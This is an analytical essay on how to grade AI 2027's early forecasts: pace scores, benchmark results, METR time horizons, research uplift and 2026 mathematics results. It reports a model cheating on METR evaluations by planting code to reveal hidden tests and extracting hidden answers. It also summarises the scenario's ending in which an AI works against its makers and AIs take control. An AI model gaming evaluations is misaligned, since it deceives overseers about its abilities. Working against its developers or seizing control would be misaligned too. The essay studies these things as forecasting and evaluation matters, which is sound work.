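# Combining AI 2027's early hits and misses into one verdict

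## What AI 2027 said about 2025 and 2026

*AI 2027*, published on 3 April 2025 by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, is a scenario of how artificial intelligence might develop between mid-2025 and the end of the decade, told in short dated chapters. In the 2027 chapters, AI systems take over the work of AI research at a leading American company, and by that December they far exceed human ability in every field. The earlier chapters cover 2025 and 2026 and contain claims specific enough to check against events. The results so far are mixed, and it is not obvious how to combine them into a single verdict.

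### Authors, purpose and dates

Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author, wrote an earlier forecast in the same style, *What 2026 Looks Like*, in 2021. He left his job as a researcher at OpenAI in 2024 and then founded the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario. Eli Lifland is a competitive forecaster, Thomas Larsen founded an AI policy organisation, and Romeo Dean, then a Harvard student, forecast computing power and security. Scott Alexander, a blogger, rewrote the drafts to make them more engaging. In an August 2026 interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, Lifland recalled that the first draft dated from early 2024. The team wrote one period at a time, asking what would happen next, until they reached an ending. They then discarded the draft and started again, and repeated this several times.

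The AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* gives predictive accuracy as its goal on its current website and states that the story is not a recommendation. The project wanted predictions concrete enough that people could work out years later who had been right.

The year in AI 2027's title was the authors' mode, the single year they thought most likely, rather than their median, the date by which they gave even odds that the event would have happened. The median falls later than the mode when the possible dates trail off far into the future. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) lists the medians from when AI 2027 was published. Kokotajlo's was 2028 for artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI that matches human experts across intellectual work. Lifland's was 2031 for AGI and 2030 for the coding milestone that the scenario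 places in March 2027.

Kokotajlo's median had been 2027 when the project began. The team kept the date because 2027 was still his most likely year and because changing it would have been annoying, as Alexander admitted in *Introducing AI 2027*, his launch post on Astral Codex Ten. Alexander suggested reading the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", which leaves about a one in five chance that events move as fast or faster. The team therefore expected events to run somewhat behind the scenario, so a lag does not by itself mean they were wrong. By January 2026, Kokotajlo's median had moved to the end of 2030 and Lifland's to the start of 2035. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), published in August, reported little further change, with dates slightly earlier than in the team's previous update.

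### The chapters for 2025 and 2026

AI 2027 centres on OpenBrain, a fictional company that stands in for whichever American developer leads and is three to nine months ahead of its rivals. Its successive models are called Agent-0, Agent-1 and so on.

AI 2027 describes companies in mid-2025 advertising AI agents that carry out multi-step computer tasks, such as ordering a burrito. Footnotes give the scores. The agents reach 65% on OSWorld, a benchmark of basic computer tasks on which a typical skilled person scores about 70%. They reach 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems from GitHub, the code-hosting site. By early 2026 OpenBrain has released Agent-1, which scores 80% on OSWorld and 85% on Cybench, a set of hacking tasks from professional competitions. It also scores 1.3 on RE-Bench, a set of research-engineering problems on which a score of 1 matches a human expert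 baseline. Agent-1 knows more facts than any person but still fails at simple long tasks, such as beating a video game it has not played before.

Because of that weakness, forecasters pay so much attention to the time horizon, which is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate. A 50% horizon of two hours means that the model succeeds at half of the tasks that take a skilled person two hours, however long the model itself takes. The AI Futures Project took its trend from METR, which measures AI capabilities. METR had found that horizons on coding tasks doubled every seven months from 2019 to 2024 and every four months after that. The horizon the scenario implies for a given date depends on the forecasting model used. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) puts the 80% horizon at the end of 2026 at about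 three working weeks on the project's original forecasting model and about a year on its newer one. Both figures assume that AI progresses at the scenario's speed.

The other capability measure is research uplift, which the scenario calls the AI R&D progress multiplier. It measures how many times faster AI software research goes with AI help than without it. The scenario puts uplift at 1.5 in early 2026, meaning that OpenBrain does in one week the research that would take a week and a half without AI. Uplift covers all the work of finding better algorithms, including the time experiments take to run, so a tool that doubles coding speed raises it to well under 2. It excludes growth in computing power. AI 2027 attributes about half of AI progress to that growth, and so estimates that a tenfold uplift speeds up overall progress only about fivefold. Uplift reaches 1.9 at the end of 2026, and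 its further rise drives the events of the 2027 chapters.

In AI 2027, AI companies' revenues triple over 2025, OpenBrain's valuation reaches $1 trillion, and annual spending on data centres doubles to $400 billion. OpenBrain's own network of data centres has cost $100 billion so far and draws 2 gigawatts. For 2026, the website's side panel lists OpenBrain's revenue as $35 billion, while the authors' later grading refers to $55 billion. The two figures are compatible because the larger one is a run rate, meaning current revenue scaled up to a full year. A company that takes in $3 billion in December has a run rate of $36 billion, but if it has been growing steadily, its revenue for the year is lower than that.

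In AI 2027, adoption (how widely and deeply firms and people use AI) lags behind what the systems can do in tests. The computer-using assistants of 2025 struggle to find users, although many companies find ways to fit agents into their work and coding agents begin to change programming. By late 2026, AI has taken some jobs and created others. The market for junior software engineers is in turmoil, people who can manage teams of AIs do very well, and the stock market has risen 30% that year.

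Most of the politics in AI 2027's account of these years involves China, which has about 12% of the world's AI computing power and whose best models trail OpenBrain's by about six months. In mid-2026 China's leader commits to a national effort. The state begins to nationalise AI research, directs over 80% of new chips to a development zone beside the Tianwan nuclear plant, and plans to steal OpenBrain's model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). In the United States, 10,000 people protest against AI in Washington in late 2026, and the Department of Defense starts to contract OpenBrain directly.

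AI 2027's forecasts for 2025 and 2026 largely extend existing trends in computing power, algorithms and benchmark scores. Its authors considered them much better grounded than the forecasts for later years, when they thought events might plausibly move up to about five times slower or faster than described.

### The 2027 chapters

In January 2027 Agent-2 triples the pace of OpenBrain's algorithmic progress, and in February China steals its weights. Agent-3 follows in March and is a superhuman coder, an AI that can do any coding task that the company's best engineer can do, faster and more cheaply. The multiplier on algorithmic progress rises from 4 in March to 10 in June and about 50 in September. By then Agent-4 is a superhuman AI researcher, better than the best people at all AI research work. This is the takeoff, the period in which AI-driven research takes systems from full coding automation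 to superintelligence. The government tightens security after the theft and, in August, draws up plans to take over rival companies' data centres. In October a whistleblower leaks evidence that Agent-4 is working against its makers, and officials and executives form a joint oversight committee. The scenario then splits into two endings. In the AI Futures Project's account of the race ending, the committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4, which builds a successor loyal to itself. The AIs gradually take control and in 2030 kill almost everyone. In the slowdown ending OpenBrain switches to a safer way of building AI, and this works, though Lifland told AXRP that the people in that version could not be very confident that it would.

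### Three kinds of claim

Some of AI 2027's claims about 2025 and 2026 are numbers with dates. For example, AI 2027 forecast a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, which anyone can compare with the best published score.

Other predictions are dated events, such as the Defense Department contract in late 2026. These either happen in the stated period or don't, but the answer can depend on the wording. Kokotajlo and colleagues originally wrote that the department "quietly begins contracting" OpenBrain directly. On the current website, it "quietly but significantly begins scaling up contracting". If the department had signed its first such contract in 2025, the original sentence would be wrong about the date, but the reworded one could still come true.

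AI 2027's remaining statements about these years describe the general state of AI. It says that agents in 2025 are "impressive in theory" but "in practice unreliable". It sets no threshold for reliability, so graders have to use their own judgment. Even an accurate description may not have been much of a forecast. For example, one passage explains how a company trains its model on a written list of principles. The AI Futures Project noted in its own grading that this was already true on the day of publication, and called it an easy prediction.

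Most of AI 2027's numbers are in footnotes and the website's side panel, while the main text is mostly events and descriptions. A grader who works from the main text therefore assesses partly different forecasts than one who works from the footnotes.

### Why the results do not combine by themselves

In February 2026, AI 2027's authors graded their quantitative predictions for 2025 and estimated that progress was at about 65% of the scenario's pace, though individual results varied considerably. OpenAI's annualized revenue reached about $20 billion, against $18 billion in the scenario. Its valuation was $500 billion in October 2025, a level the scenario has companies reaching in June. The best SWE-bench Verified score they counted for mid-2025 was 74.5%, against the predicted 85%.

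AI 2027 gives no method for combining its early hits and misses into one verdict. Most of its claims carry no probability, so a grader can't tell a miss on something the authors thought nearly certain from a miss on something they thought unlikely. They did include things they thought unlikely. In a footnote to the Defense Department contract, they wrote that they were "not at all confident" about that form of financing and chose it to be concrete. Lifland recalled giving the AIs' particular goals a probability of perhaps 10% or 20%.

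He also gave a reason for not writing down the most likely event each month. Suppose a very strange event has a 3% chance of happening in any given month. A writer who always picks the likelier option will leave it out every time, yet the chance of it happening at least once in two years is about 52%. A story made only of likely months would be too uneventful as a whole. This is a fair defence of the method, but it means a plain count of hits and misses penalises the authors for details they never expected to get right.

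AI 2027 does not rank its claims by importance. Lifland came closest to a ranking sixteen months later, when he told AXRP that the team had tried to give the most likely course for timelines, misalignment (AIs acquiring goals their makers did not intend) and government involvement, and had filled in the rest. This does not settle how much weight to give a revenue figure relative to a benchmark score.

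"Ahead" is also ambiguous, since it can mean ahead of the scenario or ahead of what most people expected. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* lets readers distinguish the two, because it covers a survey in which 421 people forecast AI results for the end of 2025, several on measures that the scenario also used.

| Measure | Scenario | Survey median for end of 2025 | Result at end of 2025 |
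|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 85% by mid-2025 | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld | 65% by mid-2025, 80% in early 2026 | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench | 85% in early 2026 | 62% | 82% |
| RE-Bench | 1.3 in early 2026 | 1.1 | 1.13 |

The Cybench result was 20 points above the survey's forecast but slightly below AI 2027's figure for the following months. The OSWorld result was also well above the survey's forecast, but close to the scenario's path or slightly under it. The two comparisons differ most on revenue. The combined run rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was $30.4 billion, nearly twice the survey's median of $16 billion, while OpenAI's revenue was only about a tenth above the scenario's figure.

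Half of the survey's respondents expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, and Epoch AI thought they were probably more bullish about near-term progress than almost anyone else. Most other people were presumably more surprised. Some results were lower than forecast, though. SWE-bench Verified scores finished the year below the forecasts of both the survey and the scenario, and only about 0.6% of Americans named computers or technological advance as the country's most important problem, compared with the 2% the respondents expected.

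## Turning each result into a pace score

AI 2027's forecasts come in dollars, percentages, hours and multiples, so a grader has to put the results on one scale before combining them. The simplest way is to divide each observed figure by its forecast, but the ratio doesn't show how late a result is. Suppose a company's revenue and its number of data centres are both half what a scenario predicted. If the scenario has revenue doubling every four months and data centres doubling every two years, revenue is four months behind and data centres are two years behind. Tests with a maximum score cause a different problem. The best model had already reached 72% on SWE-bench Verified when AI 2027 came out, so the ratio for its forecast of 85% would have been 0.85 even with no further progress.

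In their February 2026 grading for the AI Futures Project, Lifland and Kokotajlo converted the result of each numerical forecast into a "pace of progress" multiplier, or pace score. A score of 1 means that progress is matching the scenario's pace, 2 means it is twice as fast, and 0.5 means it is half as fast.

### The formula

Lifland and Kokotajlo explained what the score means but did not write out a formula. Their definition implies this one:

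pace score = time the scenario takes to reach the observed level ÷ real time elapsed

A quantity's pace score is the time AI 2027 predicted it would take to reach its current level, divided by the time it actually took, with both times counted from the scenario's publication on 3 April 2025. If a quantity took ten months to reach the level the scenario predicted after five, its score is 0.5.

If a quantity grows at a steady exponential rate from the same starting level in the scenario and in reality, its score equals the scenario's doubling time divided by the real one, no matter when the grader checks. For example, if the quantity doubles every four months in the scenario but every six in reality, then after 12 months it has really doubled twice. That takes 8 months in the scenario, so the score is 8/12, or 0.67. After 36 months it has doubled six times, which takes 24 months in the scenario,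 so the score is again 0.67. If the starting levels differ, or if growth is not exponential, the score can change from one check to the next even while real growth continues at the same rate.

The formula also works in reverse, turning a score into a date. AI 2027's takeoff runs through 2027, so it begins about 21 months after publication and ends about 33 months after. Dividing both by 0.65, the overall pace in the February grading, gives 32 and 51 months, or December 2027 and June 2029. The AI Futures Project published a range of late 2027 to mid-2029, so it very likely used this formula or something close to it. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo (2026) made a similar conversion and put full automation of coding in 2028. In August, he tried paces of 75% and 60% in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* and got mid-2027 and early 2028. For those paces, the formula gives August 2027 and March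 2028.

These conversions assume the pace so far will continue. Lifland and Kokotajlo did not expect it to, because they thought growth in training compute and in the research workforce would slow. After adjusting for this, they moved their takeoff forecast to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

### OpenAI's valuation

OpenAI was worth $300 billion when AI 2027 came out. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives the same valuation for OpenAI's $40 billion funding round, counting the new money. The company took about six months, until October 2025, to reach the $500 billion that the scenario gives for June.

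The scenario's own time depends on which day in June the grader picks. The first of June is 1.9 months after publication and gives a score of 0.32, while the last day is 2.9 months after and gives 0.48. Lifland later cited the result as 44% speed, which corresponds to about 22 June (roughly 2.6 months divided by 6), so the graders probably used a date in late June. When a forecast names only a month, the choice of day can change the score this much if the grader checks it soon after publication, but the same four weeks would make little difference after three years.

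The score also depends on the real date used. A private company gets a new official valuation only when someone buys its shares, so its score falls every month between sales and then jumps. Dividing by the nine months to the end of 2025, when the grading period ended, instead of the six months to October would have lowered the score from 0.44 to 0.29, although OpenAI would have been worth no less. A few months after the grading, Lifland thought that valuations were about back on the scenario's path, because prices in private markets were close to the $1 trillion that the scenario has for April 2026. A change from 0.44 to about 1 within months mostly reflects how irregularly valuations move, so a single score of this kind is weak evidence about the speed of AI progress.

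### SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified is harder to score because AI 2027 gives only one point on the forecast path. It predicted a gain of 13 percentage points, from 72% to 85%, by mid-2025. The actual gain was 2.5 points, about 0.19 of the prediction, based on the 74.5% that the AI Futures Project counted for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1. On a set of 500 problems, that is about 12 more solved, compared with the 65 more predicted.

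Converting that result into a time-based score requires an assumption about the path from 72% to 85%. The simplest is a straight line, which reaches 74.5% after 19% of the period. If "mid-2025" means the end of June, that is 17 days after publication. Anthropic released Opus 4.1 in early August, about 124 days after publication, so the score is 17/124, or 0.14. If "mid-2025" means the end of August, the line reaches 74.5% after 29 days and the score rises to 0.23. The time-based score equals the share of the predicted gain only when the path is a straight line and the grader measures both at the deadline.

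After the deadline, the two measures diverge quickly. By the end of 2025, the best score Epoch AI had recorded was 80.9%, so models had achieved 0.68 of the gain forecast for mid-2025. On the straight line, the scenario had reached 80.9% by June or July. Dividing the months the scenario took by the nine that had really passed gives a score between 0.22 and 0.38. Both measures are correct, but the share alone suggests that the forecast mostly came true, while the time-based score measures speed and shows that the result was very late. The August update dropped the mid-2025 benchmark forecasts from its calculation.

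Both measures are distorted when a test is near its maximum, because a percentage point near the top doesn't represent the same amount of progress as one in the middle. Models failed 28% of the problems at the start. The forecast would have cut failures to 15%, nearly halving them, while the actual result cut them to 25.5%, a reduction of about a tenth. The remaining problems are also likely to be the hardest, and some may be impossible to pass because the test is faulty, as OpenAI later found for SWE-bench Verified. Progress usually slows near such a ceiling. If the scenario's path rose quickly at first and then slowed, it would have passed 74.5% sooner than the straight line implies, and the time-based score would be even lower.

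A common correction is to compare the logarithm of the odds of success instead of the percentage. The odds are the share of problems solved divided by the share failed. They were 2.6 at the start, 5.7 in the forecast and 2.9 in the result. On this scale, models achieved 0.16 of the forecast gain instead of 0.19. The correction makes little difference here because the real gain was so small. The narrow range matters more. The start and the forecast were only 13 points apart, so every extra point on the test adds almost 0.08 to the share of the forecast gain achieved.

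The choice of published result can therefore change the conclusion. *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025) called the forecast "remarkably close", using scores of 80% for Opus 4.1 in August and 82% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 at the end of September. At 80%, Opus 4.1 would have achieved 0.62 of the predicted gain instead of 0.19. The scores probably differ because developers often publish a second, higher score, for which the model makes several attempts at each problem and submits the most promising one. AI 2027 did not specify which kind of score it was forecasting. The lower score is closer to how people ordinarily use a model, and the graders had a good reason to prefer it if the 72% starting point also came from single attempts.

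*Checking in on AI-2027* also compared levels. The 82% result was three points below the forecast of 85% and came about a month after August. This is a reasonable way to judge whether a forecast was close, but it doesn't measure pace because it leaves out how little of the 85% was left to gain when the forecast came out.

### The choice of reference curve

The formula needs a curve that gives the scenario's level on every date. For the time horizon, that curve comes from the forecasting model behind AI 2027, and the graders had more than one curve to choose from.

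Lifland and Kokotajlo scored METR's 80% horizon against two trajectories. The score was 1.04 against a central trajectory from their April 2025 forecasting model, chosen from those in which the superhuman coder arrives in March 2027. The same measurements scored 0.66 against the erroneous trajectory in the graph they had originally shared. The AI Futures Project added that its newer forecasting model would have given a score between the two, had it existed in April 2025.

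A score of 1.04 means that by the end of 2025, reality had reached the point the scenario reaches around 11 January 2026, about a week and a half ahead. A score of 0.66 means it had reached the point the scenario reaches at the end of September 2025, three months behind. Both scores are based on the same AI systems and the same METR measurements.

The faulty graph is the fairer choice for judging whether the published forecast held up, because it is what readers saw in April 2025. The corrected trajectory follows from the model the authors had actually built, so it is more useful for judging whether their reasoning was sound. A correction that forecasters make after the results are in, and that improves their own grade, deserves some suspicion, but here the graders disclosed the error and published both scores.

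The measurements can change as well. METR replaced its set of tasks with a new version in January 2026, and the graders adjusted their calculation to match. Without this adjustment, part of any change in the score would come from the new tasks rather than from better models.

The choice of curve will matter more for the end of 2026. The forecast horizon for that date is about a year on the project's newer forecasting model and three working weeks on its original one. The newer figure is roughly 17 times as long, a gap of about four doublings. A horizon of several months would be well ahead of the original curve and behind the newer one.

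### The starting level and the 0.17 score for uplift

Research uplift scored about 0.17, which means it advanced by less than two months of the scenario in the ten months from April 2025 to February 2026. The graders' estimate of uplift in early 2026 was therefore about what AI 2027 had assumed for late May 2025.

The main cause was a lower estimate of the starting level. When the team wrote AI 2027, METR had not yet published its trial in which experienced programmers took longer with AI tools than without them. The team later decided that its original estimate of uplift in early 2025 had been too high. In replies to readers, the AI Futures Project said that its estimate for late 2025 was about the same as its original estimate for early 2025. Uplift had risen over the year, but from a lower level than the scenario assumed.

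An invented example shows how this produces such a low score. Suppose uplift in the scenario rises in a straight line from 1.25 at publication to 1.5 ten months later, while real uplift rises from 1.04 to 1.29. Both rise by 0.25, so real uplift is growing as fast as the scenario predicted. But the scenario reaches 1.29 after only 1.6 months, and 1.6 divided by 10 gives a score of 0.16. If both lines continue at the same rate until the end of 2026, 21 months after publication, the score rises to 0.6. Growth hasn't sped up, but the original gap is now a smaller share of the elapsed time.

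Steve Newman, a software engineer who writes about AI, cited the uplift figure as a reason to doubt the 65% headline. He argued that uplift was the most important part of AI 2027's forecast, and that by the authors' own estimate it was only 17% of what they had predicted. Kokotajlo replied that the low figure came from the revised starting estimate. He wrote that the line had about the slope the team expected but was lower throughout, which he considered very different from progress being only 17% as fast as expected.

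Lifland also replied, pointing out that nobody can observe uplift directly, so any figure for it is an educated guess. He said he had been unsure how to handle the revised estimate, and confirmed that the calculation compared the team's best guess for February 2026 with the unrevised figure for April 2025. He also corrected Newman's wording, writing that the pace of progress was "17% slower than we predicted". Newman then added corrections to his essay.

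Lifland's figure almost certainly means 0.17 times the predicted pace, and "slower" was probably a slip. A pace 17% slower than predicted would be a score of 0.83, and it would put uplift in February 2026 at the level the scenario had for December 2025. But the team had said that uplift at the end of 2025 was similar to its original estimate for the start of the scenario, which implies a score close to zero. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* also describes uplift's pace as "so much lower than the others", which would be an odd description of 0.83.

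Newman's original version doesn't work either. The scenario has uplift at 1.5 in early 2026, and 17% of that is about 0.26. Uplift of 0.26 would mean AI was making research nearly four times slower.

The AI Futures Project thought the uplift score of 0.17 was "arguably" too harsh, and it is too harsh as a measure of how fast uplift grew during 2025. If Kokotajlo is right about the slope, a grader who lowered the whole scenario curve to match the revised starting estimate would get a score near 1. But in the scenario, the level of uplift determines how much research speeds up, so a company that gets less help from its AI than OpenBrain does is behind OpenBrain, whatever the reason. The August update described the gap as a real way in which events were behind schedule, though it called "pace" a less natural word for uplift than for the other measures. Two numbers would describe uplift better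 than one: how many months it is behind the scenario, and how fast it is growing now.

Anyone could look up OpenAI's valuation and the best SWE-bench result for April 2025, but the starting and finishing levels for uplift are both estimates, made by people grading their own forecast. A modest change to either estimate can change the uplift score a lot. The February grading used a single estimate for uplift from publicly available AI and from companies' internal systems, while the August update separated the two.

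### Results with no pace score

The formula does not work for claims that have no curve. For example, AI 2027 has China's leader begin to nationalise AI research in mid-2026, and until that starts, there is no observed level to look up. A grader can calculate only an upper limit on the pace. If the event was due by the end of June 2026, 15 months after publication, and had not happened a month later, reality was moving at less than 15/16 of the scenario's pace, or 0.94, which rules out almost nothing. If it still had not happened by the end of 2026, the limit would be 0.71, and it would keep falling. China might never nationalise its AI companies, in which case the limit would approach zero even if AI progress were exactly on schedule.

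Early events cause the opposite problem. An event due after 20 months that happens after four would score 5. If that event were a political decision, it could outweigh several benchmark scores averaged with it. Lifland and Kokotajlo avoided both problems by judging such events in words rather than scoring them. In August they wrote that China's national effort did not seem to have begun, because they would probably have heard about it if it had.

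In the AI Futures Project's method, the grader first checks whether events are roughly on track or "veering off in a different direction entirely", and estimates their speed only if they are on track. Pace scores therefore depend on the assumption that reality is following the scenario's path, and can't be used to test it. Good scores for computing power and revenue would look the same if the politics had gone in another direction.

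Some quantities in AI 2027 stay roughly constant, such as OpenBrain's lead of three to nine months, so they have no pace either. The graders put the real lead at the end of 2025 at no more than two months. That is clearly shorter, but the scenario has no date on which the lead is that short, so we have no scenario time to put into the formula.

AI 2027 also predicted that some things would not happen. One prediction was that AI systems in ordinary use in 2025 would no longer cause incidents as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024, such as Google's Gemini telling a user to die. In July 2025, Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, produced hateful posts and called itself "MechaHitler". The graders considered this equally extreme. But a footnote in AI 2027 excluded behaviour that users deliberately prompt, and Grok's was only partly prompted, so the graders left the question open instead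 of marking the prediction wrong.

In other cases, such as the size of the largest training run, the formula produces a number that means very little. The graders' best guess was that by the end of 2025 no leading company had trained a model with substantially more compute than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025, before AI 2027 came out. That would mean no growth and a score of about zero. But companies keep these figures secret, the graders described their uncertainty as extremely wide, and one undisclosed training run could completely change the result. The score for public attention to AI also means little. The survey that the graders used showed no increase, and in August they called this their biggest predictive error. But they also thought that AI had plainly become more prominent over the previous year, and wondered whether they had picked the wrong survey.

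Finally, the formula cannot use tests that did not exist when the team wrote AI 2027. The AI Futures Project listed newer benchmarks among the measures it considered most important for 2026, but it had no forecasts for them, apart from the time horizon. The benchmarks the formula can score therefore date from early 2025 or before, and leading models are more likely to be close to the maximum score on them.

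## Capabilities: mathematics, coding and agent reliability

AI 2027 made no forecast about mathematics for 2025 or 2026, although AI made some of its clearest gains there. Its capability forecasts for those years cover coding, computer use, hacking and research engineering. Actual progress has lagged most of these forecasts by a few months to more than a year.

### Mathematics

In July 2025, experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for secondary-school students. Both scored 35 out of 42 points, enough for a gold medal. The problems are hard, but they have known solutions that a very strong student can find in a few hours.

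FrontierMath Tier 4, a test that Epoch AI launched the same month, is closer to research. Professional mathematicians wrote the problems, each with a definite answer that a computer can check. The best model at launch solved about 5% of the 50 problems. In September 2026, OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-6 Astra solved 97.6%, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, rounds this to 98%.

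The two scores come from different versions of the test. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) corrected errors that had affected 42% of all FrontierMath problems, and it has 43 problems instead of 50. These errors can't explain the low score in 2025, because even if 42% of the original Tier 4 problems had wrong answers, a perfect solver would still have scored 58%.

In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis he had developed with an internal version of the company's Claude model. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and describes where a certain function equals zero, which determines how prime numbers are distributed. According to IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Alpöge directed the project towards a promising approach, and Claude then made advances beyond his command of the mathematics.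 The proof is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step.

A computer-checked proof can still be wrong if the formal statement differs from the theorem mathematicians care about, or if the checking program has a bug. Members of the Lean community tested for both problems within a day. Two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched the statement of the Riemann Hypothesis in Mathlib, the community's shared library. They also ran several independent checkers on the proof. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that two of these checkers come with formal proofs that they cannot accept an incorrect proof. On 21 November, the two organisations that support Lean and Mathlib certified that the statement and the proof were correct.

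Their certificate covers the classical hypothesis, but not the more general version, for a wider family of functions, that Alpöge also claims to have proved. James Maynard, an Oxford mathematician, noted that no human yet fully understands the argument. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a proof, has not decided whether to pay.

The mathematics results do not count as a hit for AI 2027. It mentions mathematics only in passing, as a field where answers are easy to verify and where certain training methods therefore already worked. It also predicts that AI will do well at coding, partly because code gives easy feedback. The mathematics results fit that reasoning, since a computer can check a formal proof as well as it can run a program. But AI 2027 gives no score or date for mathematics, so a grader who gave it credit would be choosing the field after seeing the results.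 The jump from 5% to 97.6% in 14 months counts for or against only forecasters who gave a number for mathematics.

A model that does well in mathematics also may not do equally well in coding, on which AI 2027's later chapters depend. Epoch AI combines results from many tests into a capability index, with separate versions for each subject. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that Astra scored a record 170 in mathematics but 164 in software engineering, three points below Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1.

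### Time horizons in 2026

For coding, the AI Futures Project, which published AI 2027, relies most on METR's time horizon. It has called this measure "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs" (quoted in Transformer's *Against the METR graph*). *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) timed people with relevant expertise on a set of tasks, then had AI models attempt the same tasks. It fitted a curve that gives a model's chance of success at each task length and read the horizons off that curve.

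Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, had a 50% time horizon of 5 hours and 20 minutes in METR's January 2026 figures. By May, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. It cautioned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable because the task set had too few tasks that long.

METR published a new set of tasks on 20 November, including some that would take people far longer than those in the old set. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) used the new set to evaluate public models. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reported that the best models, including Astra, could now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length was doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

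In the AI Futures Project's original forecasting model, the 80% horizon would reach about three working weeks, or 120 hours, by the end of 2026 if events moved at the scenario's speed. Astra's reported week is about 40 hours, and it is probably a 50% horizon, since that is METR's headline measure. When METR published its figures for OpenAI's GPT-5, tdo (2025) pointed out in *tdko's Shortform* that the model had a 50% horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes but an 80% horizon of only 25 minutes. If Astra has the same ratio between the two, its 80% horizon is about seven hours. That is a sixteenth of the forecast, or four doublings short, which would take more than 14 months to make up at the current rate. If the reported week were instead an 80% horizon, the shortfall would be about six months.

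This is a much worse result than a year earlier, when the 80% horizon was almost exactly on pace with the same forecasting model. The forecast curve gets steeper over time, and the end-of-2025 comparison mostly covered its flatter part. To go from GPT-5's 25 minutes in August 2025 to 120 hours in December 2026, the horizon would have had to double about every two months. The steepest part is still to come, because Kokotajlo and colleagues suggested that by March 2027 AI systems might complete, with 80% reliability, software tasks that take skilled people years.

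Time horizons have still grown very fast by historical standards. *METR Time Horizons* (2026), a forum post from early in the year, calculated that they were growing about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024. The post predicted that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) used a large share of computing budgets. Tenfold a year equals a doubling every 3.6 months, so METR's November figure shows no slowdown yet.

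These figures are sensitive to METR's choice of tasks and statistical assumptions. When METR (2026) replaced its tasks in January, its estimate of GPT-5's horizon rose by 55%, while its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%. The estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. In March, METR corrected its statistical assumptions in *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), which lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20%. A change of 55% equals a little over two months of growth at the current rate, which is enough to alter a pace score but not to close a gap of four doublings.

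Cheating is harder to correct for. In June, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had run with its standard agent software. In some tasks the model planted code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests, and in another it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The model's estimated time horizon depended heavily on whether METR counted such runs as failures, counted them as successes or left them out. The new tasks add another uncertainty, because METR partly relies on estimates of how long the longest ones would take a person.

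### Why SWE-bench Verified fell out of use

AI 2027's other coding forecast, 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, was still unmet at the end of that year. Later scores are of limited use, because in February 2026 OpenAI, which had helped create the test, stopped treating it as a useful measure of coding ability.

OpenAI had audited 138 of the 500 problems, choosing ones that models often failed. At least 59.4% of those 138 had faulty tests that reject correct solutions, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. The audit also showed that leading models had seen some of the problems during training. A commenter on a July 2025 forum post had already raised this possibility, because the original SWE-bench problems had been public since October 2023. Epoch AI rated the benchmark "Flawed" in September 2026.

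If the audit is right that 82 of the 138 problems (59.4%) are faulty, they make up 16.4% of the whole test. A model that solved every sound problem and failed every faulty one would score 83.6%, slightly below the 85% that AI 2027 predicted. A model could still reach 85% by passing some faulty problems, through luck or because it remembered the accepted solutions, but a score that high might have reflected memory as much as skill.

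This rough ceiling makes the slow progress later in 2025 less informative. Models finished the year at 80.9%, within three points of the ceiling, so a model that was better at programming would have had little room to score higher. The ceiling doesn't explain the miss in mid-2025, when the best score was still nine points below it.

### Did agents turn out less reliable than forecast?

AI 2027 describes the agents of 2025 as unreliable in practice. In its first chapter, "Stumbling Agents", people share stories online of tasks the agents bungled. A common criticism, that the scenario's agents work and real ones didn't, therefore misreads its account of 2025. In its February 2026 grading, the AI Futures Project judged the scenario's description of agents broadly accurate and added that coding agents might have been slightly more reliable than it had expected.

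The forecast was also a safe one. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), a post accompanying the paper of the same name, appeared two weeks before AI 2027 and described agents as unable to reliably do even fairly low-skill computer work, such as a remote executive assistant's. AI 2027 predicted that this would still be true a few months later.

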